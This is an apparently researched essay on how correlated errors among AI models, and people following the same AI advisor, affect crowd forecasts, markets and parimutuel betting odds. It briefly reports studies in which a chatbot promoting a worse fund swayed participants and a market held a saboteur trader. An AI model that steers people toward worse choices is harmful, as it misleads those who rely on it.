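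Kim and colleagues then looked at what makes two models likely to give the same wrong answer. On Helm, which includes most of the well-known commercial models, accuracy matters far more than which company made them. They estimate that two models from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both get wrong if both have average accuracy, and on about 74% if both are one standard deviation above average. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points. Among the mostly open models on Hugging Face, a shared company adds about 7 points, a shared architecture about 8, and high accuracy in both models about 5. A person who switches between the best models of different companies therefore can't count on getting different mistakes.

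Random picking is a weak baseline, however, because exam writers try to make wrong answers tempting, and some tempt more than others. If one of three wrong answers attracts three quarters of everyone who errs, and the other two split the rest, then two test-takers with nothing in common who both err will pick the same wrong answer 59% of the time. That is almost exactly the average on Helm. Kim and colleagues have no human answers to the same questions, so their figures can't show whether the models chose the wrong answers that tempt people or different ones.

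A third test did involve people. In it, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the models' differences from the human ratings had an average correlation of about 0.65. But whenever the human rater was careless or eccentric, every model appeared to err in the same direction. This figure therefore has the same weakness as Spiro's, except that the apparent shared error comes from the rater's mistakes instead of luck.

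### Adjusting for difficulty

Models may also fail together because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose any model gets 95% of the easy questions in a test right and 45% of the hard ones, and the test has equal numbers of each. Two models that have nothing else in common will each be right 70% of the time, and their errors will have a correlation of 0.30. When one is wrong, the other will be wrong 51% of the time, instead of the 30% expected if their errors were independent.

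Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, tried to separate question difficulty from other reasons models fail together. Zinner collected 395 models' past answers to 27,842 questions and measured how much more often each pair failed together than their individual error rates would predict. The median pair scored 0.50, where zero means no more often than chance. Zinner then estimated how difficult each question was and how sharply it separated strong models from weak ones. After adjusting for both, the median correlation was −0.02, so difficulty accounted for practically all of the joint failure beyond chance.

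Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to be compared. In a second test without this gap, ten models answered 1,500 new questions, and a small positive dependence of 0.07 remained after the adjustment. The failures of Zinner's models also didn't cluster by maker, which fits what Kim and colleagues found about models from the same company on Helm.

Zinner appears to contradict Kim and colleagues. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) explain how both results can come from similar data. When they adjusted the leaderboard data used by Kim and colleagues for difficulty, most of the excess correlation shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative. Garg also co-wrote the paper by Kim and colleagues, so he is partly questioning his own earlier work.

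They then repeated the analysis using only OpenAI's models, which one would expect to be especially alike. The adjusted correlations were close to zero, but they reappeared when other companies' models were added to the data. The method has no independent measure of how hard a question is, so it infers difficulty from how many models fail. If all the models in the data share a blind spot, the questions in it are counted as hard, and adjusting for difficulty removes the correlation that the blind spot caused.

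Ten copies of one model would pass Zinner's test perfectly, even though they are as alike as models can be. Each copy answers at random according to the same probabilities, so the copies' remaining errors are unrelated once the analysis adjusts for how hard the model finds each question. Zinner's result therefore can't rule out that the models are alike, though using a mixed set of 395 models makes it less likely that the adjustment hides much similarity.

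Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the likeness among Helm's models is real, because those models may be too similar to reveal what they have in common. Hugging Face's models are more varied, and there they found two clusters that matched who had built the models rather than what the questions were about. They conclude that at least some of the likeness on Hugging Face is real.

For someone deciding whether to trust an AI advisor, why the models fail together matters less than who else fails. A person who asks three models a hard question and gets the same wrong answer from each has been misled whatever the reason, so the unadjusted figures are the right ones for this purpose. Whether a dissenter could have done better depends on whether people find the question hard too. If they do, the dissenter is probably also wrong, but a person working alone could correctly answer a question that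 is hard only for language models. The case for contrarian judgment depends most on how common such questions are, which is unknown because none of these studies gave the same questions to people.

### Ten copies in a market

Many people who consult AI consult the same model. Begin and colleagues built a small prediction market in which every trader was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions, and each had one right and one wrong answer. Ten copies started with $100 each and traded in random order, three rounds per question, for 50 questions. Each copy saw the current price, named the answer it favoured and gave its confidence. It bought shares in that answer only if its confidence exceeded the price, and the larger the difference, the more of its money it bet.

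The market favoured the right answer 67.6% of the time, while a single copy working alone was right 70.2% of the time. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent traders. On most questions, nearly all the copies were right or nearly all were wrong. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were right between 66.0% and 69.6% of the time, with no upward trend as copies were added, and the equivalent number of independent traders stayed between 1.4 and 1.5.

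It is safer to conclude that a market of copies is about as good as a single copy than that it is worse. The margin of error on 67.6% is about five points, and the paper reports the same 67.6% for a market with one saboteur among its ten traders. Other markets of ten honest copies scored 68.0% and 70.4%.

Even when the copies answered separately, with no market, their errors had a correlation of about 0.6, so seeing the same price was not the only reason they agreed. In the same test, the correlations for three other small models were between 0.61 and 0.83.

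### How preference training makes copies agree

Begin and colleagues trace much of this agreement to preference training, a late stage in making a chatbot. Companies usually build a model in roughly three steps:

1. The model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text.
2. It trains on examples of instructions followed by good responses. This is supervised fine-tuning.
3. People, or another model, compare pairs of responses to the same request and mark the better one. Training then makes the preferred kind of response more probable and the rejected kind less so.

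Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to carry out the third step. For each pair of responses, it raises the probability of the preferred one and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the model from the end of the second step. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from that copy. Over many pairs, probability becomes concentrated on the responses that raters tend to like. Copies of the trained model draw their answers from this narrower range, so they give the same answer more often.

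To test whether DPO causes the agreement, Begin and colleagues compared models from just before and just after that step:

| Model | Error correlation before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton version of Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

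The correlation rose sharply in all three comparisons. The Princeton comparison is the least convincing, because a model that is right 54.3% of the time on two-way questions is close to guessing, and guesses are uncorrelated. The two Tulu models, from the Allen Institute for AI, don't have this problem. Each "before" model differs from its "after" model only by the DPO step, so this is good evidence that preference training makes copies of the same model agree. It doesn't show that preference training makes different companies' models agree, which would require before-and-after comparisons across companies.

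Training can make copies' errors more correlated without making their majority answer less accurate. Imagine a model that leans towards the right answer on 70% of questions and towards the wrong one on the rest. At first it gives the answer it leans towards only 70% of the time, so a single copy is right 58% of the time and two copies' errors have a correlation of 0.14. Training then makes it give that answer 95% of the time, which raises a single copy's accuracy to 68% and the correlation to 0.78. The majority of a very large number of copies is right on 70% of questions both before and after training, because each copy gives the majority's answer more often but that answer stays the same.

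By this reasoning, the correlation is high after preference training partly because copies of the model no longer disagree at random. The crowd's accuracy is limited by the 30% of questions on which the model leans the wrong way, and more random disagreement would not change that limit. Begin and colleagues' experiments with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, are consistent with this. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 cut the error correlation from 0.85 to 0.21 but also cut accuracy from 71.2% to 61.9%.

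### Roles and mixed models

Begin and colleagues also tried to make a market of AI traders less uniform. Giving the ten copies different roles, such as sceptic, domain expert or Bayesian (someone who revises probabilities as evidence comes in), reduced their error correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2%, against 70.4% for copies without roles, but the margins of error were more than five points, so the difference could easily be chance. Running the copies at different temperatures lowered the correlation about as much, and accuracy was 66.0%. Roles therefore look like the better option and are easy to try, though they don't change the knowledge that copies of the same model share.

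Using different models lowered the correlation most. Across four small models from different companies, the errors of two different models had an average correlation of 0.40, versus 0.68 for two copies of the same model. Begin and colleagues put the effective number for ten traders at about 2.2 when the correlation is 0.40, and at about 2.3 for a mixture of Llama and the Chinese model Qwen2.5. Those figures seem to treat every pair of traders as a pair of different models. But in a group of five Llamas and five Qwens, 20 of the 45 pairs are copies of the same model, with a correlation of about 0.6. The average correlation over all pairs is then about 0.49, which gives an effective number of about 1.9.

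All of these results come from one set of questions, TruthfulQA, which collects misconceptions that are common in human writing. Language models learn from that writing, so different models may agree on wrong answers here more than they would elsewhere. Most of the models were also far smaller than those people ordinarily consult, and small models may differ in ways that large ones don't. If accuracy makes models more alike, as Kim and colleagues found, mixing today's leading models could help less than mixing these four did.

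## Whether people's judgments converge when they use AI

Similar errors in AI models affect a crowd only if its members consult the models and then follow their advice. Estimates of how many people consult them vary widely. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) cites recent surveys in which between 54% and 70% of investors had used AI to get investment information or support a financial decision. But YouGov found that only 14% of Americans who invest without a current financial adviser say they use AI tools. The first surveys count anyone who has ever asked a chatbot about a share, and many of those people may not describe themselves as users of AI tools.

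These figures don't measure how many people act on the answers. Taha Choukhmane, a finance professor at MIT Sloan, points out that half of Americans say they use AI for financial advice, but very little is known about whether they follow it.

People who ask the same model don't always get the same advice. The 2026 working paper *AI Financial Advice* tested GPT-5.2 with requests for spending and investing advice written by a representative sample of people. The recommendations varied with the writer's gender, financial literacy and experience with AI. Two thirds of the gap between the share of stocks recommended to men and to women came from differences in the prompts they wrote.

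### The Metaculus crowd after ChatGPT

After measuring the correlation between three models' errors, Spiro looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while 179 of the Metaculus questions were open. For each question, Spiro compared the last community forecast before 1 November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023, and calculated three quantities:

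- the shift, which is how far the community's forecast moved
- the model pull, which is the models' forecast minus the community's earlier one
- the resolution pull, which is the outcome (0 or 1) minus the community's earlier forecast

The shift and the model pull had a correlation of 0.20, so the community did tend to move towards the models. But as news arrives, people also move towards the truth, and the models' forecasts often lay in the same direction. Spiro separated the two influences with a regression:

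shift = −0.015 + 0.061 × resolution pull + 0.023 × model pull

The last coefficient would be 1 if the community had moved all the way to the models' forecasts. The estimate of 0.023 means that it moved 2.3% of the way, after allowing for movement towards the truth. The estimate is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.36). If the models had no influence, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero 36% of the time.

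This result is weak evidence of no influence, because the study had little statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. If the true coefficient were 0.023, a study like this would have a 23% chance of detecting it. The coefficient would have to be about 0.063 for that chance to reach 80%.

The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, which rules out the community having largely adopted the models' views. But the upper end is above 0.061, the coefficient for movement towards the truth, so the models could have influenced the community as strongly as about three months of news did.

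The community forecast is also a median, weighted towards recent forecasts, and a median may move little when only a minority follow AI. Suppose people's forecasts on a question are spread around 40% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the models' forecast is 70%. If one person in ten switches to 70%, the average rises by 3 points but an ordinary median rises by only about 1.4. That corresponds to a coefficient of just under 0.05, an effect that Spiro's study would fail to detect about four times in ten.

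Timing is also a problem, because the later forecasts could come from as little as two months after ChatGPT's launch, when none of the three models Spiro tested existed. People who consulted ChatGPT then may have received forecasts quite different from those models' forecasts. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to AI, since their combined Brier score was about half that of the best model (lower is better). The result is therefore weak evidence about less expert people using the much better models of late 2026.

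Spiro also calculated how far the models' forecasts were too high or too low on average for each of five topics, and compared these averages with the community's. Before ChatGPT, the correlation between them was 0.87. Afterwards it was −0.28, the opposite of what one would expect if people were absorbing the models' biases. Spiro concludes that the models learned existing human biases from their training data.

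This may well be true, but the evidence covers only five topics. The correlation of 0.87 just misses statistical significance, and the later fall is far from significant. Much of the resemblance comes from technology, where the forecasts of both the community and the models were about 25 points too high. Without that topic, the correlation falls from 0.87 to about 0.55. The community's figure for technology rests on only 16 questions. If, by chance, unusually few of those 16 events happened, both people and models would appear to have been too optimistic.

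If Spiro is right, an AI advisor will often repeat a mistake that the person asking was already inclined to make. Spiro calls the model "a bias lock, not a bias source". People's judgments might not become much more alike, because they were already similar, but people would lose some of the corrections that come from talking to someone who disagrees.

### Investors who follow the advice

There is better evidence that people follow AI advisors when investing. Baldinger studied a US wealth management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. The data link investors' conversations with the assistant to their later trades. Because investors started using it at different times, Baldinger could estimate its effect by comparing changes in purchases between investors who had started using it and those who had not.

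Using the assistant increased investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. An index fund holds all or most of the stocks in a market index, so it spreads money widely. Baldinger also estimated return loss, the expected return investors give up, at the level of risk they take, because their portfolios are poorly diversified. Return loss fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points among investors with the least diversified portfolios.

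In *Your Portfolio on AI*, Gupta (2026), who supervises Baldinger's doctorate, gives more detail on Baldinger's results. Gupta reports that investors acted within ten trading days on 36% of the answers that recommended buying something. Some of these investors would have made the same purchase anyway.

A change to the platform's standing instructions to the model provides a cleaner test. In December 2025 the platform encouraged the model to recommend specific investments, and in January 2026 it reversed the change. The share of answers with an explicit recommendation to buy rose from 18% to 33%, then fell to 6%. The share of purchases that went to funds rose by 8 percentage points, then fell by 8. Investors did not choose when the instructions changed, so a growing interest in funds is unlikely to explain the rise and fall in their purchases.

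The advice was highly concentrated, with 54% of the recommendations going to a single Vanguard fund that covers the whole US stock market. But two investors who each swap a handful of favourite shares for that fund are both better diversified, even though their portfolios become almost identical. A contrarian who goes back to a few shares picked at random takes on more risk with no increase in expected return.

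Convergence can also leave people no better off. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected daily stock recommendations from several language models. The models recommended undiversified portfolios, chosen mainly by how much media attention companies received, which did not earn significantly abnormal returns. Investors who ask for a fund may therefore converge on very different advice from investors who ask for hot stocks.

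People also follow advice that is plainly bad for them. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, but one that promoted the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when participants were told that it came from a bank with a disclosed interest. Human advisers with an incentive to promote a fund had less influence.

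A chatbot can also preserve differences between people. *The double-edged mind* (Damm, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) found that users can prompt an unbiased chatbot to validate beliefs they want to hold. Two investors with opposite views might therefore both become more confident after consulting the same model.

### When several AI advisors agree

When AI advisors tend to make similar errors, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, but the people who consult them may not realise this. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people respond to panels of one, three or five AI advisors.

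Participants read short profiles of real people and predicted, yes or no, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to see a partner again. Each participant did one of these tasks, with 50 cases. For each case, they gave an initial answer, read the advisors' predictions and explanations, and gave a final answer. The comparison of panel sizes involved 260 people. Another 88 saw panels of three advisors with human faces and names, which did not significantly change accuracy.

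With three advisors instead of one, average accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on the dating task rose from about 64% to 68%. Panel size did not significantly affect accuracy on the reoffending task. Panels of five were not significantly better than a single advisor on any task, perhaps because a three-to-two split left people unsure what to do.

Unanimity had a much larger effect. The table shows how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the single advisor, or most of the panel, was wrong:

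| Task | One advisor | Three, all wrong | Three, two wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 49% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 73% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 56% | 32% | 65% |

People were far more likely to keep a correct answer when a single advisor dissented than when all the advisors agreed. But unanimity was not assigned at random, so part of the difference may come from the cases on which the advisors agreed.

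Participants treated agreement as a sign that the advice was correct. Some described counting votes, and one wrote that after the AI repeatedly disagreed, "the majority seemed more correct". This was reasonable in this experiment, because when the advisors all agreed, they were right more often than usual. The advisors were decision trees, simple models that reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests, and GPT-4o only wrote their explanations. Tsuchiya and Baba chose trees that were each right on exactly 70% of the cases but often differed on individual ones.

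Three leading language models with similar errors would agree much more often, and their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right. If people responded to that agreement in the same way, consulting the three models would make them abandon more of their correct answers while adding little information. The experiment didn't test this directly, because it didn't compare similar advisors with dissimilar ones.

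### Better individuals, worse groups

AI advice can make each person in a group more accurate but make the group's average estimate less accurate, because it makes their errors more correlated. Suppose ten people make unbiased estimates with an error variance of 1 and an error correlation of 0.2. Their average has an error variance of 0.28. If they all start using the same AI advisor, and this cuts each person's error variance to 0.7 but raises the correlation to 0.6, the error variance of their average rises to about 0.45.

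*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites a study in which AI advice improved individual accuracy but harmed the wisdom of the crowd. But AI help can also reduce the errors people share. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 576 medical novices at a Chinese teaching hospital learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans, some with help from a predictive AI system that was not a language model. In the second experiment, novices who had AI help with earlier diagnoses were more accurate when they later worked without it, and they shared fewer errors. In the first, AI help during training also improved individual accuracy, but those novices shared more errors than novices who had help during diagnosis, which limits what a committee gains by combining their judgments.

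The novices probably shared many beginners' mistakes that the AI system could correct. But fewer shared errors don't necessarily mean that errors are less correlated. If two people err independently on 30% of scans, they are both wrong on 9% of them. If each person's error rate falls to 20% and their errors remain independent, they are both wrong on only 4%, but the correlation is zero in both cases. A committee benefits when its members make fewer errors, but it still needs to know whether the remaining errors come mostly from the AI system.

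Outages are another way to measure convergence, because users don't choose when they happen. Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, found that during ChatGPT outages, investors' opinions diverge more and stock prices move together less. This suggests that ChatGPT normally makes investors' opinions more alike. The finding doesn't show whether those opinions are more or less accurate.

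There is less evidence about forecasting. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a preregistered study in which AI assistance improved people's forecasts even when researchers prompted the assistant to be overconfident. The study did not isolate the reason. People may have copied the assistant's probabilities or used its information to improve their own reasoning. Their errors would probably be less alike in the second case.

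Some convergence may be avoidable. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that people who used AI ideas produced more similar creative work. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports no such effect for story plots when the ideas came from AI models playing varied characters. The sample was small, and because story plots have no right answer, the finding doesn't show that varied characters would make forecasters' errors less correlated.

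### How many people have to follow

How much an AI advisor affects a group depends on the share of members who adopt its answer, which is the share who ask it multiplied by the share of askers who follow its advice. How large that share must be to matter depends on how the group combines its members' judgments, or how a market rewards them.

A group's average judgment can remain accurate even when a good many people copy the same advisor. Suppose a fraction *f* of a very large group copies one advisor, everyone else judges independently, and the advisor is as accurate as each of them. The independent errors cancel out, leaving *f* times the advisor's error, so the group's average is as accurate as that of 1/*f*² independent forecasters. That equals 100 forecasters if 10% copy, about 11 if 30% copy, and only four if 50% copy.

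Majority votes are more fragile. If voters who judge alone are right with probability *p*, a very large group can outvote a wrong advisor only if fewer than 1 − 1/(2*p*) of its members copy it. That threshold is 17% when voters are right 60% of the time, 29% when they are right 70% of the time (as found earlier), and 37.5% when they are right 80% of the time.

In a parimutuel pool, followers' effect on the odds depends on their share of the money. Suppose followers put all their money on one horse, and everyone else's money is divided among the horses in proportion to their true chances. If followers supply a fraction *f* of the pool and the takeout is *t*, a bet on any other horse has an expected return of (1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*) per unit staked. The bet is profitable when *f* exceeds *t*, so with a 20% takeout, followers must supply more than a fifth of the money.

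Tsuchiya and Baba's results give a rough idea of whether real people reach such levels. Their participants' initial answers were right 64% of the time on average, which puts the voting threshold at about 22%. When a single advisor was wrong, people gave up correct answers 51% of the time on income, 27% on reoffending and 44% on dating, all above the threshold. But everyone in the experiment had to read the advice. If only half had read it, the rates across the group would have been about 26%, 14% and 22%, so the advisor's mistakes would clearly have decided the vote only on income. People are also probably less accurate on the questions an advisor gets wrong, which would lower the threshold.

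Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely measure either share for a particular decision. Surveys usually measure only whether people use AI at all, and Gupta's figure of 36% includes investors who would have bought the same fund without advice. Researchers could measure both shares better by recording people's intended choices before they see the advice, as Tsuchiya and Baba did, and by counting the people who never ask for it.

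## When sharing the winnings makes the popular choice a poor bet

A parimutuel pool pays more on less popular outcomes. A bettor can therefore gain by betting against the crowd, even when the crowd has picked the likelier winner, if enough of the money is on that pick.

### What a small bet returns

Suppose an outcome has probability *p* and holds a share *s* of the money staked, and the operator keeps a takeout of *t*. If the outcome happens, each £1 on it collects (1 − *t*)/*s*. On average, a small bet therefore returns

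(1 − *t*)*p*/*s* per £1 staked

The bet has to be small because a large one would noticeably raise *s*.

With a takeout of 20%, a bet is profitable on average if the horse's chance of winning is more than 1.25 times its share of the money. A horse with a 10% chance is a good bet if it holds less than 8% of the money, even though it will lose nine times out of ten. A horse with a 60% chance that holds half the money is a bad bet, returning an average of 96p per £1, even though bettors have underrated it. If every horse's share of the money equals its chance of winning, every bet returns an average of 80p per £1, and neither followers nor contrarians have an edge.

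### When AI followers all back the favourite

Imagine a race between two equally good horses, A and B, with £1,000 in the betting pool. People who follow one AI advisor bet £400, all on A. Everyone else bets £600, split according to the true chances, so £300 goes on each horse. After a 20% takeout, £800 is left for the winners.

| | Chance of winning | Money staked | Payout per £1 if it wins | Average return per £1 |
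|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | £700 | £1.14 | £0.57 |
| B | 50% | £300 | £2.67 | £1.33 |

This can happen even when the advisor is right, because its followers mistake the most likely winner for the best bet. If A's true chance is 70% and the advisor correctly names it as the more likely winner, the other bettors put £420 on A and £180 on B. Each £1 bet on A then returns 68p on average, while each £1 bet on B still returns £1.33, though B loses seven times out of ten.

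Each horse that the followers ignore returns (1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*), where *t* is the takeout and *f* is the followers' share of the pool, so it is a good bet when *f* exceeds *t*. At the 30 North American tracks in *Parallax and Tax* (Green, Lee and Rothschild, 2019), the takeout ran from 15% to 21% on simple bets and from 12% to 31% on more complicated ones, such as naming the first two horses in order. For the ignored horses to be good bets, followers of a single advisor would therefore have to supply more than a threshold of between about an eighth and a third of the money.

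The result is very different if followers spread their stakes according to the advisor's probabilities. If those probabilities are right, each horse's share of the money equals its chance however many people follow, and there is no edge for anyone. If the advisor gives a horse probability *q* when the truth is *p*, a bet on that horse is profitable only if

*f*(1 − *q*/*p*) > *t*

For example, suppose the advisor gives A an 80% chance and B a 20% chance, when their true chances are 70% and 30%. With a 20% takeout, betting on B is profitable only if more than 60% of the money follows the advisor. People who back only the top pick are betting as if every other horse had no chance (*q* = 0), which is a much larger error than most advisors would make. A contrarian therefore has more to gain when people ask an AI which horse will win than when they ask for each horse's chances and bet accordingly.

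### How quickly contrarians use up the profit

The profit on B disappears as other people notice it. In the race between equal horses, suppose that contrarians supply £200 of the £1,000 and put it all on B. The followers still have £400 on A, and the remaining £400 is evenly split. B now has £400 bet on it and pays £2 per £1 bet when it wins, which is a return of exactly £1 on average, so the profit is gone once contrarians supply a fifth of the pool. A still returns only 67p on average, so the followers are still making a poor bet, but nobody can profit from that by betting on B.

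Even less contrarian money removes the profit if the neglected horse is unlikely to win. The profit disappears when contrarians' share of the pool reaches (*f* − *t*)(1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the favourite's chance of winning. With a 70% favourite and the same followers, that share is under 9%.

A lone contrarian can't win much from the pool either, because each extra pound lowers the payout on the pounds already staked. If the pool starts with £700 on A and £300 on B, the most profitable stake on B is about £74, which earns an average profit of £11. If three contrarians each stake that much without knowing about the others, they put £222 on B between them and lose about 6% of it on average. Like the followers, they ignored how many others would reach the same conclusion. An AI advisor that told all its users to back the neglected horse would repeat this mistake on a larger scale.

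### Longshots are usually worse bets

These examples assume that everyone who ignores the AI bets in proportion to the true chances. The main objection to contrarian betting is that real racetrack bettors usually put too much on longshots instead, a pattern known as the favourite-longshot bias. As a result, a contrarian who backs unpopular horses without knowing anything about them does worse than someone who follows the crowd.

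Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, used data on every US race from 1992 to 2001, covering 6.4 million horse starts. Betting on horses at 100/1 (a $100 profit on a winning $1 bet) or longer lost about 61% of the money staked, while betting at random lost 23%. They put the loss from backing the favourite in every race at 5.5%. That looks too small, because Green and colleagues read the paper's estimate for a horse at 1/1 as a loss of about 15%, and many favourites start at longer odds.

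Green and colleagues found much the same pattern in 238,297 more recent starts, with an average takeout of 17%:

| Final odds | Average loss per $1 bet |
|---|---|
| 1/1 | 15 cents |
| 20/1 | 29 cents |
| 30/1 | 37 cents |
| 50/1 | 47 cents |

Backing favourites isn't profitable either. Snowberg and Wolfers found no simple strategy that made money. The bias also extends beyond racing. Whelan's *Research on Economics of Sports Betting* summarises a 2026 study that found big losses on cheap contracts, the equivalent of longshots, in the prediction market Kalshi.

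The bias raises the number of AI followers that a contrarian needs to break even. If followers supply a fraction *f* of the pool and everyone else bets as before, the return on each horse they ignore is its old return divided by 1 − *f*. A bet on that horse breaks even when *f* equals its old percentage loss. Followers would have to supply 29% of the pool for a bet to break even on a horse that used to start at 20/1, and 47% for one that used to start at 50/1. A contrarian would do better to look first at the second or third favourite. The earliest AI followers might make the odds more accurate, because they would be backing horses that other bettors had neglected.

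The size of the bias varies from place to place. Studies from 1988 and 1994, covering about 5,300 races in Hong Kong and 1,700 in Japan, found none. Hanyu and colleagues found a mild bias in more than 63,000 Japanese races from 2004 to 2023. Their simplest regression implies an average return of 82% of the stake on horses that pay 8.6 times the stake when they win, 79% on those that pay 25.5 times, and 70% on those that pay 82.7 times.

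### Why informed betting leaves favourites underbet

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2010) explain the bias without assuming that anyone enjoys risk or misjudges probabilities. In their basic model, every horse is equally likely to win as far as the public knows. The race then proceeds as follows:

1. Each bettor privately receives some evidence about the winner and revises the probabilities.
2. All the bettors place one bet of the same size at the same moment, so nobody can see the final odds first. They enjoy betting enough to accept the takeout.
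3. Each of them backs the horse that their own evidence favours. Because the evidence is informative, they pick the winner more often than chance would.
4. The pool closes and the final shares appear. An observer can now treat every bet as a piece of evidence and work out each horse's chance.

Favourites are underbet if the chance calculated in the last step is greater than their share of the money. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's example there are two horses, and each bettor has a two-thirds chance of picking the winner. An odd number of people bet, and one horse ends up with exactly one bet more than the other. The remaining bets cancel out as evidence, so the leading horse's chance is two thirds however many people bet. But its share of the money depends heavily on their number:

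| Bettors | Leader's share of the money | Leader's chance of winning | Average return with no takeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 67% | 67% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 1.11 |
| 101 | 50.5% | 67% | 1.32 |

With larger leads, the gap can be enormous. If 101 people bet and split 56 to 45, the leader has 55% of the money, but its lead of 11 independent bets puts the odds that it will win at 2,048 to 1. Everyone would then want to switch to the leader, but betting has already closed.

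When there are few bettors, chance influences the shares of bets more than evidence does, and people bet too much on the most popular choice. A lottery is the extreme case, because nobody has any evidence about which numbers will come up. Every combination is equally likely, so popular combinations always have a lower expected return. Ottaviani and Sørensen derive this from the rules of the game, so it holds however people choose their numbers.

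Even so, picking unpopular numbers may only reduce the loss. According to Ottaviani and Sørensen, lottery designers typically make the number of combinations about equal to the number of tickets. Take a simplified lottery with *N* combinations and *N* tickets, where each ticket costs £1 and the holders of the winning combination share half the takings. The only holder of a combination has one chance in *N* of winning half of *N* pounds, so gets back 50p on average. If two people hold the same combination, each gets back 25p on average. If everyone picks at random, the average return is about 32p. Avoiding popular numbers is sensible, but in this lottery it can't raise the average return above 50p per £1 ticket.

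Some evidence from Japan supports this account. Hanyu and colleagues found that the bias was weaker on tracks in poor condition, where private evidence about the horses is probably less reliable. It was also weaker for bets on which two horses would finish first and second, where the money is spread over many more outcomes. But it was also weaker in races with more betting in the last five minutes, which doesn't obviously follow from the theory. Hanyu and colleagues suggest that these races attract more poorly informed bettors, but they had no direct way to check.

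Snowberg and Wolfers prefer the explanation that bettors overestimate small chances. They compared it with the explanation that bettors like risk, using bets on the first two or three finishers, and found that misjudged chances predicted the prices better. But when Hanyu and colleagues simulated races in which bettors did not misjudge the horses' chances, a model with distorted probabilities still fitted the final odds best. Misjudged chances and not knowing the final odds may both play a part. An AI advisor that gives accurate probabilities could correct people's misjudgments, but it could not show them the final odds before they bet.

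### When bettors share a mistake

This model depends heavily on the bettors' evidence being independent. With enough independent bettors, the final shares would reveal the winner almost perfectly, which is far from what happens at a racetrack. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2008), in *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?*, acknowledge that the bias would be less extreme if bettors' evidence overlapped.

Ottaviani and Sørensen's 2010 paper includes a version with a common error. The bettors' evidence concerns a shared clue rather than the winner directly. The clue points to the winner only some of the time, and even an unlimited number of bettors can't learn more than it contains. They show that a less reliable clue lowers the return on favourites, making them less underbet.

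The same set-up implies that favourites can become overbet if people agree about the clue more often than the clue is right. Suppose a clue points to the winner of a two-horse race 70% of the time, and a large crowd bets with no takeout:

| Bettors who read the clue correctly | Return on the horse it favours | Return on the other horse |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.17 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 3.00 |

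A newspaper's account of how a horse looked in training might be a clue of the first kind, because readers will interpret it differently. An AI advisor that names a horse is closer to the last kind, because nearly everyone who asks can read the answer correctly. The advisor is equally accurate in the top and bottom rows, but in the bottom row its users no longer disagree about what its answer means.

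This reversal depends on followers ignoring how many others are following. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that everyone backs the horse they think is more likely to win. In a large crowd, that becomes a poor bet once the horse's share of the money exceeds the clue's reliability, because the other horse then pays better on average. Bettors who understood this would switch horses until the average returns were equal.

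In the model, the odds are the same whether the clue fails because everyone has misread the evidence or because it rained. A contrarian who backs the neglected horse in every such race gains equally from both. But the cause matters to a well-informed outsider, because only a shared misreading gives them a chance to tell in advance which races the crowd has wrong.

A horse that has drawn a large share of the money is probably better than its odds suggest if many people with separate evidence backed it, but worse if they all repeated one advisor's answer. The odds look the same in both cases, so a contrarian needs some idea of where the money came from or a good independent estimate of the horse's chances.

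### A forecast that the track publishes

Bettors at North American racetracks have long shared a simpler kind of advisor. Before betting opens, each track publishes "morning-line" odds, an official's prediction of the final odds. These don't affect payouts, but Green and colleagues argue that many bettors take them at face value.

The morning line overstates longshots' chances of winning and understates favourites'. In data that Green and colleagues collected over 17 months between 2016 and 2018, horses with a morning line of 30/1, which implies about a 3% chance of winning, won only 1.1% of the time. Those with a morning line of 1/1, which implies about 40%, won 56% of the time. Bettors badly overbet longshots at tracks where these errors were large, but the final odds showed no favourite-longshot bias at tracks where the morning line was accurate.

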